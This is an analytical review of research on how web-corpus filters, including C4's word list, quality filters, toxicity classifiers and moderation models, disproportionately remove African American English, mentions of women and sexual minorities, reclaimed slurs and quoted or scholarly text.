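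| Classifier's probability that the text is AAE | Documents in C4 | Share in which readers found AAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The readers rejected more than half of the texts in every band, and rejected the most where the classifier's confidence was highest. Many of the rejected texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne.

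The reason is probably the move from tweets to web pages. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), Blodgett and O'Connor kept tweets that scored above 0.8, and later researchers applied that threshold to other kinds of text. A tweet's score depends partly on its sender's neighbourhood, but web pages have no such data, so their scores depend only on vocabulary. Natural AAE writing consists mostly of words that all English speakers use, which pulls its score towards the middle. A page that lists only rappers' names lacks those words, so its score stays high. On the web, a very high score is therefore probably a better sign of keyword spam than of dialect.

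The check also covers only documents that scored 0.5 or more. There were about 60,000 of these, at most around a fifth of the documents that the classifier counted as AAE. It counted the rest because AAE was their most likely label, even though its probability was below 0.5.

### What is the 42% a percentage of?

The 42% from 2021 is the share removed from pages whose vocabulary resembles that of tweets from Black neighbourhoods. If the readers' verdicts hold for the whole set, about two in five of those pages contain AAE. The 42% is therefore consistent with almost any loss of real AAE. The list could have removed every page of real AAE and hardly any of the others, or no real AAE and 70% of the others.

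Readers in *Data Caricatures* found AAE more often among the texts that the list had removed than among those it had kept. If that is true in general, the loss of real AAE must be higher than the measured 37%. Suppose readers would confirm as AAE half of the 166,000 removed texts and 30% of the 281,000 kept ones. The list would then have removed about 83,000 real AAE texts and kept about 84,000, a loss of one half. These two rates are invented, and the study supports only the first being higher than the second. Only a quarter of the readers' sample came from the version of C4 without the list, so the evidence is thin, but it favours a large loss.

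The other result comes from a program that searches for 17 grammatical constructions, including the habitual "be" in "He be driving" and the absent "is" in "He at home". All 17 were less frequent after the word-list filtering. The absent "is", which had been the most frequent, fell sharply. Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may therefore affect some speakers more than others, depending on region and class.

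So the 2021 auditors were probably right that the list removes a large share of AAE, but 42% is not a reliable estimate of that share. Every other figure from this classifier needs the same caution. The 32% loss for Hispanic-aligned English comes from the same tweet-based model, and these readers didn't check it. AAE's 0.07% share of C4 may be nearer 0.03% if the readers' verdicts also hold for the low-scoring texts. It could also be higher, since the classifier must label some AAE as White-aligned, and the readers saw no such pages.

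### Imitations

Of the C4 texts in which the readers found features of AAE, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those (70%) looked machine-written. Others came from companies, including one that invited customers to "ball out" by clicking a link. Since only two in five of the texts scoring 0.5 or more had these features at all, only about one in five looks like AAE from someone who speaks it. A builder who restored everything the word list had removed would also restore a good deal of imitation AAE.

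Song lyrics also make the results harder to interpret. Nearly 15% of the AAE-labelled documents shared a run of eight tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics, and 12% still did after word-list filtering. Lyrics are real writing by Black artists, but they are a poor guide to everyday speech, such as how people talk to a doctor or a landlord.

The readers also judged 28.9% of the remaining AAE texts unsuitable for a language model to produce, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Both rates were higher before filtering, so the list did remove some of what its users wanted to exclude. These two figures need more caution than the rest because the readers barely agreed about suitability (kappa 0.19), and their agreement about stereotypes was no better than chance. The study was meant to collect their own views, so it didn't give them detailed definitions, and the figures reflect the opinions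 of only three people.

### Sixteen newer filters

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters that use trained models, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality filters. They took 235,490 texts from RedPajama-v2, a large, lightly filtered pool of web text, half labelled AAE and half White-aligned. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE texts lower scores on average.

The test doesn't establish that modern filters penalise AAE as heavily as the word list does. It included only texts that scored at least 0.8 for their dialect, and when readers checked C4 texts with AAE scores that high, they confirmed fewer than a third as AAE. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" in the test was something else, quite possibly keyword spam that a quality filter ought to reject. That could also explain why two of the three exceptions were filters that favour text resembling Wikipedia,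 which probably contains little AAE. Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia-based filter gives especially high scores to pages about music, so it might also score a page of rappers' names highly. The test also compared average scores, which don't show how many texts each filter would delete at the threshold a builder uses.

A second test used more reliable material: transcripts of conversations with AAE speakers, 50,000 tweets and the lyrics of 10,000 songs. Eleven filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. The test included no White-aligned speech, so it only compares kinds of AAE with each other and can't show bias against the dialect as a whole. Deas and colleagues point out that transcripts of AAE conversations are rare online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

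### Well-known women and men

The two studies of mentions avoid the dialect problem because they don't depend on knowing who wrote a page. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl. Software picked out personal names, matched them to Wikipedia articles and looked up each person in Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. This gave an average of 128,025 mentions per sample, sorted by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and members of minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions each filter removed.

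| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Three toxicity classifiers | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.1–0.7 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

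(OpenWebText is a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.)

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men. It removed mentions of post-colonial people at a slightly lower rate than mentions of Westerners of the same sex.

Part of the gap between women and men comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. "Model" similarly moved into the top five for post-colonial women. Men's occupations hardly changed. People who use these lists want them to remove pages such as a pornographic site's index of performers. The study doesn't give separate rates for women in other jobs, so it can't show whether mentions of female novelists or politicians are also more likely to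 be removed than mentions of male ones.

The men's figure may also be too high. The five most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in the test names somebody, so some of those matches must be men called Dick, such as Dick Cheney. Without them, the list would remove fewer men and the gap would be wider. One of the slur list's most frequent matches was "married to", a phrase found in almost any biography.

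These rates come from applying the list to one sentence at a time. C4's rule would delete a mention if a listed word appeared anywhere on the same page, so it would remove considerably more than 1.6 to 4.2%. The method also counts only people with a Wikipedia article, most of whom are Western men.

### Transgender people and Central Americans

The 2026 study by Stranisci and colleagues searched pages from the same crawl for nationalities and words such as "transgender", as well as names. It tested the Shutterstock list, the slur list, two toxicity classifiers and three guardrails (models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people are using it). The table shows some of the results, as percentages of sentences flagged.

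| Sentences that mention | Shutterstock list | Dolma's toxicity classifier | Llama-Guard, Meta's guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 |
| Men | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 |
| Women | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 |

The rates are so high because they cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The first column shows how often the Shutterstock list was one of the filters that flagged a sentence, so it doesn't mean that the list deletes half of all sentences about men.

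This can create a difference where there is none. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the list flags 30 in each set. The other filters flag ten more about the first group and 30 more about the second. The list then accounts for 30 of the 40 flagged sentences about the first group (75%) and 30 of the 60 about the second (50%), even though it flagged the same share of all sentences about each. The 76.8% for transgender people may reflect a real excess, but the table isn't enough to establish one because it leaves out the sentences that no filter flagged.

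The finding about women has better support, because the previous study counted every mention and found a gap in the same direction. The finding about transgender people has some indirect support from the guardrails, which played no part in selecting the sentences. All three flagged transgender mentions at least about one and a half times as often as cisgender ones. But two of the three agreed fairly closely with the Shutterstock list overall (kappa about 0.5), so they may have been flagging the same sexual vocabulary.

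The Central American result is the most dramatic in the study and also the hardest to believe. The paper doesn't report how many sentences it is based on, only that every region had at least 50. The slur list flagged 0.2% of the Central American sentences, so it must have matched at least one, and a single match rounds to 0.2% only if there were at least 400 sentences. That is a respectable sample if the sentences are independent of each other, as the study's confidence intervals assume, but much weaker evidence if they came from a handful of sites.

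Ordinary writing about Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations scheme the study uses, can't easily explain a rate of 99.3%. Election news, recipes and travel writing would surely have set off another filter sometimes without containing a word from the Shutterstock list. Pornographic pages that use nationalities as categories would produce such a figure, perhaps with the same text repeated many times. This is a guess that reading the sentences would settle. Until then, the result shouldn't count as evidence that the list removes writing about Central Americans in general, especially as the earlier study found that the list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Westerners.

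### Would people keep the flagged text?

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and say whether they would remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept came from a review praising two characters, a lesbian and a Black drag queen. Dolma's classifier had flagged another, which explained how a wart is examined.

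The researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, which are likely to be the doubtful cases, so the 88.5% is not an error rate for filters in general. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 because both nearly always chose to keep. They also saw the sentences out of context, and a harmless sentence can come from a page that is mostly pornography.

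The students also had a generous standard, since their instructions were to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it. One student would have kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Elsewhere, the students marked similar material for removal because it treated sex workers as goods. Many corpus builders would delete both. The most common reasons for keeping a text were less contentious. The students cited practical information for 76 sentences and the expression of a political view for 54.

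### Home inspectors and mothers

Lucy and colleagues used the "About" pages where website owners introduce themselves to identify a group's writing without guessing from dialect. They collected 10.3 million websites from crawls between 2020 and 2023 and extracted each owner's interests, occupation and country where the page gave them. They then ran ten quality and language filters on another page chosen at random from each site. None of the filters was a list of offensive words, so the study provides no evidence about C4's list, but it is the best evidence here on whose writing the alternatives remove.

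For most of the filters, Lucy and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. A group that loses 20% of its pages is therefore losing them at twice the average rate, but the researchers chose that average rate.

The biggest differences were between subjects, which evidently matter more than the prestige of the writer's job. A filter modelled on GPT-3's, which gives higher scores to text like Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 23% of those by estate agents. When the researchers set it to keep only the top 10% of pages instead, it kept 38% of those by news correspondents. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored higher with all five of the model-based quality filters, but the correlations were only between 0.17 and 0.23, so prestige accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in scores.

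The Wikipedia-based filter removed between 18% and 20% of pages by people who called themselves "mummy", "mommy", "mama" or "momma", about twice the average. In the study of famous names, a similar filter removed fewer mentions of women than of men. A filter could keep articles about actresses and still remove what mothers write about their children. However, Lucy and colleagues did not measure gender, and these roles stand out from a list of 780, so the result is only a lead for further research.

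Nearly every filter removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals', even though companies can pay editors to polish their prose. Company pages tend to be short and repetitive. The rules DeepMind used for its Gopher model, which test things like length and repetition, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'.

The language filter CLD2 removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, even though the researchers had already restricted the collection to pages that were probably in English. Some of these pages also had paragraphs in another language, and others contained foreign names of people, places and products that led the software to misidentify the language. Eastern Asian sites include many product catalogues, which score low wherever they come from, but Asia still had the lowest scores from all the language filters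 after the researchers controlled for subject matter. They found no convincing link with national wealth. The country labels are rough, since a hand check found that only about 79% of sites came from the country they mentioned most.

### Does a word list or a quality filter cost more?

The findings about women, sexual minorities and AAE each appear in more than one audit of the Shutterstock list. This repetition is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two AAE counts use the same classifier and the two studies of women share a crawl and two authors. Still, a list made up largely of sexual words is likely to remove text about groups whose names appear often on pornographic sites. No regional finding is repeated in this way. The Central American result concerns mentions and may come from a few sites, while the Asian result concerns authors and language filters.

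Which kind of filter does more harm depends on whether one measures how much text it removes or how balanced the remaining text is. Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures allow a rough calculation of both for women.

| Filter | Mentions of women left in an average sample | Women's share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27,500 | 21.5% |
| Shutterstock word list | 26,400 | 21.2% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 24,100 | 22.1% |
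| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 18,400 | 24.7% |

Of the three filters, only the word list reduces women's share, by a third of a percentage point. The OpenWebText filter increases their share but removes a third of all mentions of them. If a model needs many examples to learn about someone, losing those mentions is much more serious than the small drop in share.

A fairer test would apply the word list to whole pages, as Google did. This removed 21% of the text in C4, more than the Wikipedia-based filter removed from any of the four groups, so a strict word-list rule can remove as much as a lenient quality filter. Builders can also make a quality filter as strict or lenient as they like by changing its threshold.

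The strictest quality filter appears to remove far more African American English (AAE) than the word list does. Applying Google's list to C4 cut AAE's share of documents from 0.11% to about 0.08%. Deas and colleagues put the share at 0.03% in FineWeb, a very large English web corpus. In FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier judged educational, they put it at 0.0009%, roughly a thirtieth of that. Some of the removed text was surely keyword spam that the dialect classifier mistakes for AAE, but a filter that selects textbook-like writing is also unlikely to keep conversational writing of any kind.

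On this evidence, quality filters probably remove more text overall, while word lists probably have a more disproportionate effect on groups associated with sex. A quality filter can't replace a word list, because quality filters are poor at finding offensive text. The OpenWebText filter discarded 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. The Wikipedia filter kept at least 90% of the flagged sentences. Builders who want text that is both clean and well written will therefore tend to use both kinds of filter, and a page will have to pass both.

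Such comparisons are getting harder because developers' reports have become vaguer, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful or low-quality text, which is too little detail for anyone to repeat the filtering and count what it removed.

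## What happens to reclaimed slurs?

The word list used to filter C4 includes at least one slur that some members of the insulted group use among themselves, which may partly explain why the filter removes so much African American English. Reclaimed slurs are harder for a word-list filter to handle than "sex" or "condom", because the friendly use and the hostile use can occur in identical sentences. People who know the speaker can usually tell which is meant, but it is much less clear that anyone can tell from the text alone.

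### From insult to self-description

People have used "queer" as an insult for people they took to be homosexual since the late nineteenth century. By the 1980s, it was the most common and most harmful slur for gay and transgender people, according to *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021). Activists angry about the handling of AIDS and rising anti-gay crime then founded groups such as Queer Nation. Some Queer Nation members produced a flyer for New York's 1990 Gay Pride Parade, titled "Queers Read This", that urged readers to take the word for themselves. Nylon's *Where Does The Word “Queer” Come From?* quotes the group's explanation that the word reminded them how other people saw them.

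The activists wanted a name for everyone outside the usual norms of sex and gender, not another word for "gay", and they had no wish to blend in with straight society. Much of the public missed this. When Brontsema studied the word in *A Queer Revolution* (2004), television programmes were using it as a fashionable synonym for "gay", and other people were still using it as an insult. The 1995 Longman dictionary, from the same in-between period, warned that "queer" was offensive when used by people who were not homosexual. Today the word is mostly an umbrella term, though some people still shout it as abuse.

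The philosopher Robin Jeshion, as summarised by Jusińska, sees reclamation as a kind of ordinary language change. A few people use a slur in a new way, others copy them, and a new convention forms, often alongside the old one. Jeshion distinguishes two outcomes. In pride reclamation, the group offers the word to everyone as a proper name for itself, as happened with "queer". In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves as a sign of camaraderie, and outsiders still may not say it. Her main example of this is the best-known slur against Black people.

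A web crawl contains pages from every stage of a slur's reclamation, but a word list is compiled at a particular time. If a dataset builder uses a fixed version of the list, the filter can keep deleting a word after it has become a respectable name.

### Prohibited words and echoes

Philosophers disagree about why slurs offend, and so about what changes when a member of the targeted group uses one. Anderson and Lepore (2011) argue in *Slurring Words* that the offence does not come from what the speaker claims about the target. If it did, denying the claim would remove the offence, but saying that a Jewish man is not a "kike" is as offensive as saying that he is. Reporting someone else's speech does not remove the offence either. Someone who says "Eric said that a bitch ran for President" insults women herself, even if Eric only said "woman".

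Anderson and Lepore conclude that slurs are prohibited words, and that they offend because the speaker has broken a ban, whatever the words mean. Most bans have exceptions, as trade sanctions do for medical supplies. In their view reclamation is such an exception, and members of the targeted group have an "escape clause", though it has conditions. They reject the idea that the slur has gained a second, friendly meaning, because anyone could then use the word in that sense, and outsiders can't.

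This explains the exception well but leaves the ban largely unexplained. People presumably banned these words because others were using them to degrade someone, which suggests that the harm came before the ban.

The echoic view comes from the philosopher Claudia Bianchi. Jusińska explains it with an example in which two gay friends, Al and Bob, discuss a new colleague called Tom. Al says he is sure that Tom is a "faggot". He means that Tom is gay, but he is also echoing people who think gay men deserve contempt, in a way that makes it clear he thinks they are wrong, much as a sarcastic person repeats a remark to mock it. The joke works only if Bob recognises that Al rejects this contempt, and Al's being gay is strong evidence that he does. A straight colleague might feel the same way about homophobia, but anyone who overheard him use the word could reasonably take it as an insult.

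Queer Nation's explanation of its name fits this view well, since the group wanted the word to recall what hostile people thought. The view works less well for "queer" now, because most people who use the word are not echoing anyone. Bianchi accepts this and says the meaning of such words has changed. Jusińska combines the two ideas, arguing that repeated echoes eventually produce a new meaning.

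Of the two views, Anderson and Lepore's gives more support to word lists. If the word itself is banned, a program that matches its spelling will find every breach. Stojnić and Lepore later observed, in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (2025), that the mere appearance of a slur is often taboo. But a word list makes no exception for speakers who are allowed to use the word. To make one, the filter would need to know who wrote the page, which the C4 auditors thought infeasible to find out.

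On the echoic view, Al has to repeat the insult in order to reject it, so a filter that deletes the insult will also delete the mockery. Choosing the entries more carefully cannot fix this. Taking reclaimed words off the list would keep the mockery but also let the abuse back in, because reclaimed words still give offence when people use them as slurs (Antony 2025).

### Arguing with the trademark office

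American trademark officials faced much the same question until 2017, because the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, barred them from registering "disparaging" names. They had to decide whether a particular word still disparaged anyone.

In 1976 a small group of women rode motorcycles at the head of the San Francisco Pride parade and called themselves Dykes on Bikes. They chose "dykes" because of its history as a slur. The group, later named the San Francisco Dykes on Bikes Women's Motorcycle Contingent, described its attempt to register "Dykes on Bikes" as a trademark in a brief to the Supreme Court (2016). It applied in July 2003, an examiner refused in February 2004, and the group sent in roughly 400 more pages of evidence. The examiner replied that adoption of the word by "a certain segment of the disparaged group" did not overcome the refusal, as quoted in Schwimmer Legal's *Dykes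 on Bikes* (2005).

The group appealed, with declarations from 23 expert witnesses, including historians and lexicologists. The office relied on two web pages. One was a stranger's list of "vulgar" English words with Spanish translations, which also included "breasts" and "condom". The other was an online copy of a 1913 Webster's dictionary. EFF, a digital-rights group, found that the man who ran the dictionary website had added the entry's warning label himself. EFF also pointed out that the office had registered names containing "slut", "whore" and "bitch", all on the list of vulgar words. Like Google's engineers, the office had used a list written for another purpose.

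The office relented in late 2005. A lawyer then sued, complaining that the name was "disparaging to men", and PinkNews' *Court rules Dykes on Bikes are not offensive* (2007) reports that a federal appeals court threw out his case. The office registered the name in October 2007, more than four years after the application. In 2015 another examiner refused to register the group's logo, on the grounds that "dyke" was disparaging.

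Simon Tam, the singer in the rock band The Slants, had the same trouble with a slur against Asian people. According to the US Supreme Court's *Matal v. Tam* (2017), he chose the name to "reclaim" the term and "drain its denigrating force". The trademark office asked what a name was likely to mean and whether a "substantial composite" of the group would find it disparaging. Neither the applicant's intentions nor membership of the group settled the matter, according to Midpage's case summary, *Matal v. Tam*. On 19 June 2017 the Court held that the bar on disparaging names violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which abolished the test and removed the need for a better one. SCOTUSblog's *Matal v. Tam* gives the vote as 8–0.

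*Queer Trademarks* examines 144 trademark applications for LGBTQ-related names over nine years. The number more than doubled after the ruling, and none of the applications used a slur to disparage anyone. This is encouraging, but people who register trademarks are not typical of people who write on the web. *Trademarks, Race, and Slur-Appropriation* is more pessimistic about racial slurs. It argues that a group's use of a slur against itself is very different from an outsider's use, and that ending the bar on registering disparaging trademarks has harmed Native Americans in particular. Lehmkuhl, in *The Aftermath of Matal v. Tam*, counts seven applications after the ruling to register the best-known slur against Black people.

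The motorcyclists knew that the office had refused them and why, and they could send evidence of who they were. The owner of a filtered web page has none of these advantages. If a corpus builder's list contained "dykes", C4's rule would probably remove the group's whole website, because its name would appear in the menu or at the foot of every page. An entry for "dyke" would also remove pages about Offa's Dyke, an early medieval earthwork on the Welsh border.

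### Do members of a group agree?

The trademark test relied on a group having an opinion about its own word. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) examined how far a group's members agree. They chose 300 posts, mostly from Twitter and existing collections of hate speech, 100 for each of three words: the best-known slur against Black people, a slur against gay men (the one Al used) and "bitch". Twenty-one people completed the task, each judging posts that contained a slur their own community had reclaimed. The team recruited them through networks for Black people, queer people and women who work in AI.

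The readers saw only the text of each post. They first imagined that its author belonged to the group and said whether the word expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Later they said whether they would want a moderation program to report the post as hate speech if its author were a member, and whether they would if the author were an outsider. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 0.8 is high.

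| Word | Kind of reclamation | Report it, if a member wrote it | Report it, if an outsider wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur against Black people | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Slur against gay men | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| "Bitch" | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Even the question with the most agreement, whether the use was derogatory, never got above 0.33.

Alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. That may explain the −0.06, if almost all the readers wanted an outsider's use of that slur reported. It doesn't explain the first column, because all the readers of a post gave the same answer about the kind of reclamation for only 3 to 7% of posts, and when they did, it was almost always "neither".

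Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One person read the post "bitches want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another read it as nonsense. Other disagreements were about the words themselves. A transgender interviewee did not reclaim the slur against gay men, because they thought it belonged more to gay men who are not transgender. Another interviewee said that Black speakers more often reclaim the form of the slur against Black people that ends in "-a", and that the form ending in "-er" more strongly signals malice. Spelling carries some information in this rare case, so a builder could list one form without the other.

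Chance and colleagues acknowledge that their study is small and that its readers were unusual. The posts were not typical either, because the team chose ones that a toxicity classifier rated as either very toxic or not toxic at all. The exact figures may therefore not hold elsewhere, but a builder who plans to ask "the community" which uses to keep should expect its members to give different answers.

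### Software that judges the same posts

Chance and colleagues also compared the readers with Perspective API, a widely used service that scores how abusive a comment is. For each post, they measured the gap between the service's score and the share of readers who wanted the post reported, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For the slur against Black people, the average gap was 0.42 when readers assumed the writer was a member of the group and 0.14 when they assumed an outsider. No post with that slur scored below 0.40. In effect, the service scored every use of the word as if an outsider had written it. For the slur against gay men, the two gaps were almost equal, and for "bitch" the scores were slightly closer to the readers' judgments of posts by members.

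Platforms are now replacing Perspective with language models. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight of these, four general models (including GPT-4o) and four built for moderation, on the same 300 posts. They asked the systems that could answer in words whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and counted a flag as "derogatory" for those that could only flag a text. They compared the results with the readers' majority verdict.

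Agreement was poor, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three words. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of the two uses to the instructions.

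WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. A word list would have done almost the same, since all 300 posts contained a slur. However, WildGuard's makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, and these posts were not requests.

The definitions helped some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, agreed more closely with the readers after Chance and Chang specified that reclaimed language was allowed. But it also became more lenient towards derogatory posts, so it would miss more real abuse.

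These results probably make the software look worse than it is. The systems date from 2024, and current models may do better. The majority verdict is also an unreliable standard when the readers agreed so little. On whether the slur against Black people was reclaimed at all, their alpha was −0.025, which is close to chance, and no system can reliably match a verdict like that. The low scores for that word may therefore reflect problems with the labels as much as with the models. WildGuard's 100% is harder to excuse, because it flagged every reclaimed post, including the clear cases.

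### Twitch

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, a moderation tool that screens live chat on the video-streaming site Twitch. They sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets through private channels. With its filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest, AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful comments and about 16% of the harmless ones. In two datasets made up largely of hate expressed without slurs, it blocked only 6 or 7% of the hateful comments.

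They then took 110 hateful comments without slurs that AutoMod had let through, and replaced the name of the targeted group in each with a slur. AutoMod blocked all 110. The comments were already hateful, so the slur alone must have changed the result.

Twitch's rules allow sensitive words used in an empowering sense, or as terms of endearment, when the intent is clear. To test this, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them, some educational and some empowering. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These percentages are less relevant to reclaimed slurs than they look, because the researchers describe the phrases as "non-slur" and GPT-4o's empowering sentences may not sound much like a person greeting a friend. The 110 altered comments are better evidence that AutoMod reacts to slurs themselves,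 though those comments were all hostile.

AutoMod was also easy to evade. When the researchers disguised 50 sensitive phrases with altered spellings, extra spaces and similar tricks, the share it caught fell from 100% to as little as 4%, depending on the trick. People determined to insult others will use these tricks, but people chatting with friends have less reason to, at least until AutoMod starts blocking their messages.

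### From chat moderation to training data

All this evidence about software comes from moderation systems, which judge short messages. Corpus builders filter whole web pages, usually with different tools and thresholds.

A word-list filter like C4's removes, by design, any page containing a listed slur, reclaimed or not. The audits suggest that toxicity classifiers may also remove reclaimed uses, since Perspective and AutoMod reacted strongly to the words themselves. But a web page usually gives more context than a tweet. The motorcyclists' website, for example, makes it obvious who runs it, so human readers and trained models might classify pages more accurately than they did posts.

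The audits can't show how much reclaimed language a filter removes from a corpus. To measure that, researchers could take a random sample of the pages a list removed because of one slur. Members of the group the slur targets would read each page in full and sort it as friendly, hostile, quotation, pornography or something else, which would show what share of the removals were reclaimed uses. A second sample, of the group's writing with or without the slur, would show how much of that writing the list had deleted. The two shares could be very different, because a few friendly pages among many removals might be half of what a small community had written.

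The C4 auditors did something similar when they read removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay", but those words are ordinary names for groups. The dialect audits counted African American English, most of which contains no slur. The readers of the 300 posts rarely agreed, so anyone who makes the missing measurement should also report how the result changes with the number of readers who have to agree.

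### Reasons to remove them anyway

Not everyone in an insulted group wants to keep the word. Brontsema describes one position in the debate, that a slur can never be separated from its history of contempt and so nobody should try to reclaim it. Anderson and Lepore mention a vocal group of African Americans who oppose even friendly use of the slur for Black people, because they think it indirectly helps spread racist ideas among outsiders. A builder who keeps pages containing the slur out of respect for Black writers is taking one side in an argument among Black people. Deleting the pages also takes a side, and it removes everything else on them, quite possibly including the objectors' own case if they spelled out the word.

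A separate worry is that a model might use the word itself. A language model belongs to none of these groups, so on Anderson and Lepore's view it has no escape clause. On the echoic view, its users have little reason to think it is rejecting the insult. A model that learns from thousands of friendly conversations that a slur is a normal way to address people may well say it to a stranger. This is a good reason to stop a model from using reclaimed slurs on its own account, but a weaker reason to keep them out of the training text, because a model that has been trained only on abusive uses of the word will probably be worse at recognising when a person means it kindly.

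## What happens to quotation, scholarship and historical documents?

Many people who write a slur on a web page are neither insulting anyone nor reclaiming the word. They are repeating what somebody else said, or discussing the word itself. Suppose that "grelk" is a slur for people from the next valley, and that someone has put it on a word list. (The word is invented, and so are these sentences.)

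| Where it appears | The sentence | What C4's rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comment | "Get off our street, you filthy grelk." | Deletes the page |
| Reply to the comment | "You called my neighbour a 'filthy grelk'. Take it down." | Deletes the page |
| Court record | "The witness said that the accused shouted 'grelk' and struck him." | Deletes the page |
| Linguistics paper | "The noun 'grelk' first appears in print in 1931." | Deletes the page |
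| Another abusive comment | "Your kind should crawl back over the hill." | Keeps the page |

The quotation marks make no difference, because the program treats them as the edge of a word. The court record and the paper are probably the biggest losses, because such documents tend to be long. Exempting text in quotation marks wouldn't help much, because people arguing online often quote without them and anyone could add them to get an insult past the filter.

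### Replies to hate

A program that takes account of meaning should do better. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, ran the first direct test of whether language models can tell using harmful language from mentioning it. They paired hateful or false statements with replies disputing them. In one pair, the statement says that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces that charge to medieval stereotypes. Replies often repeat the words they dispute. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

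They asked the models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. Separately, they asked whether the text was hate speech or misinformation, which is what a moderator cares about. The table gives some results for hate speech.

| System | Replies wrongly called hate speech | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT, a hate speech classifier | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective API's toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
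| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

GPT-4 did worse on the more abstract question of whether a reply used or mentioned the offending words, misclassifying 20% of the replies to hate speech as uses. It could evidently classify a reply as harmless even when it mistook a mention for a use. Still, the two errors tended to occur together. With hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken for uses, compared with 5% of those it had correctly identified as mentions.

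GPT-4 seemed to make more mistakes when a reply contained quotation marks. It misjudged two of the seven replies to hate that contained them (29%) and six of the 83 that didn't (7%). Gligorić and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to quote the most severe language word for word, but so few cases are very little evidence. The evidence from replies to misinformation is slightly stronger and shows a similar difference (25% against 10%).

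Then they tried teaching GPT-4 the distinction between use and mention. They defined it, explained that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave some examples, and asked the model to reason step by step. The share of replies to hate that it wrongly flagged as hateful fell from 8.9% to about 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%.

This test is of limited use to a corpus builder because it mostly covers quoted ideas rather than quoted obscenities or slurs. "Jews are born greedy" contains neither, so a word list would probably keep both the statement and the reply. The replies also argue against what they quote, and with misinformation the models made fewer mistakes when the writer used strong words such as "fake" or "lies". A court report that quotes an insult lacks such cues, because the reporter doesn't tell the reader that the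 insult was wrong.

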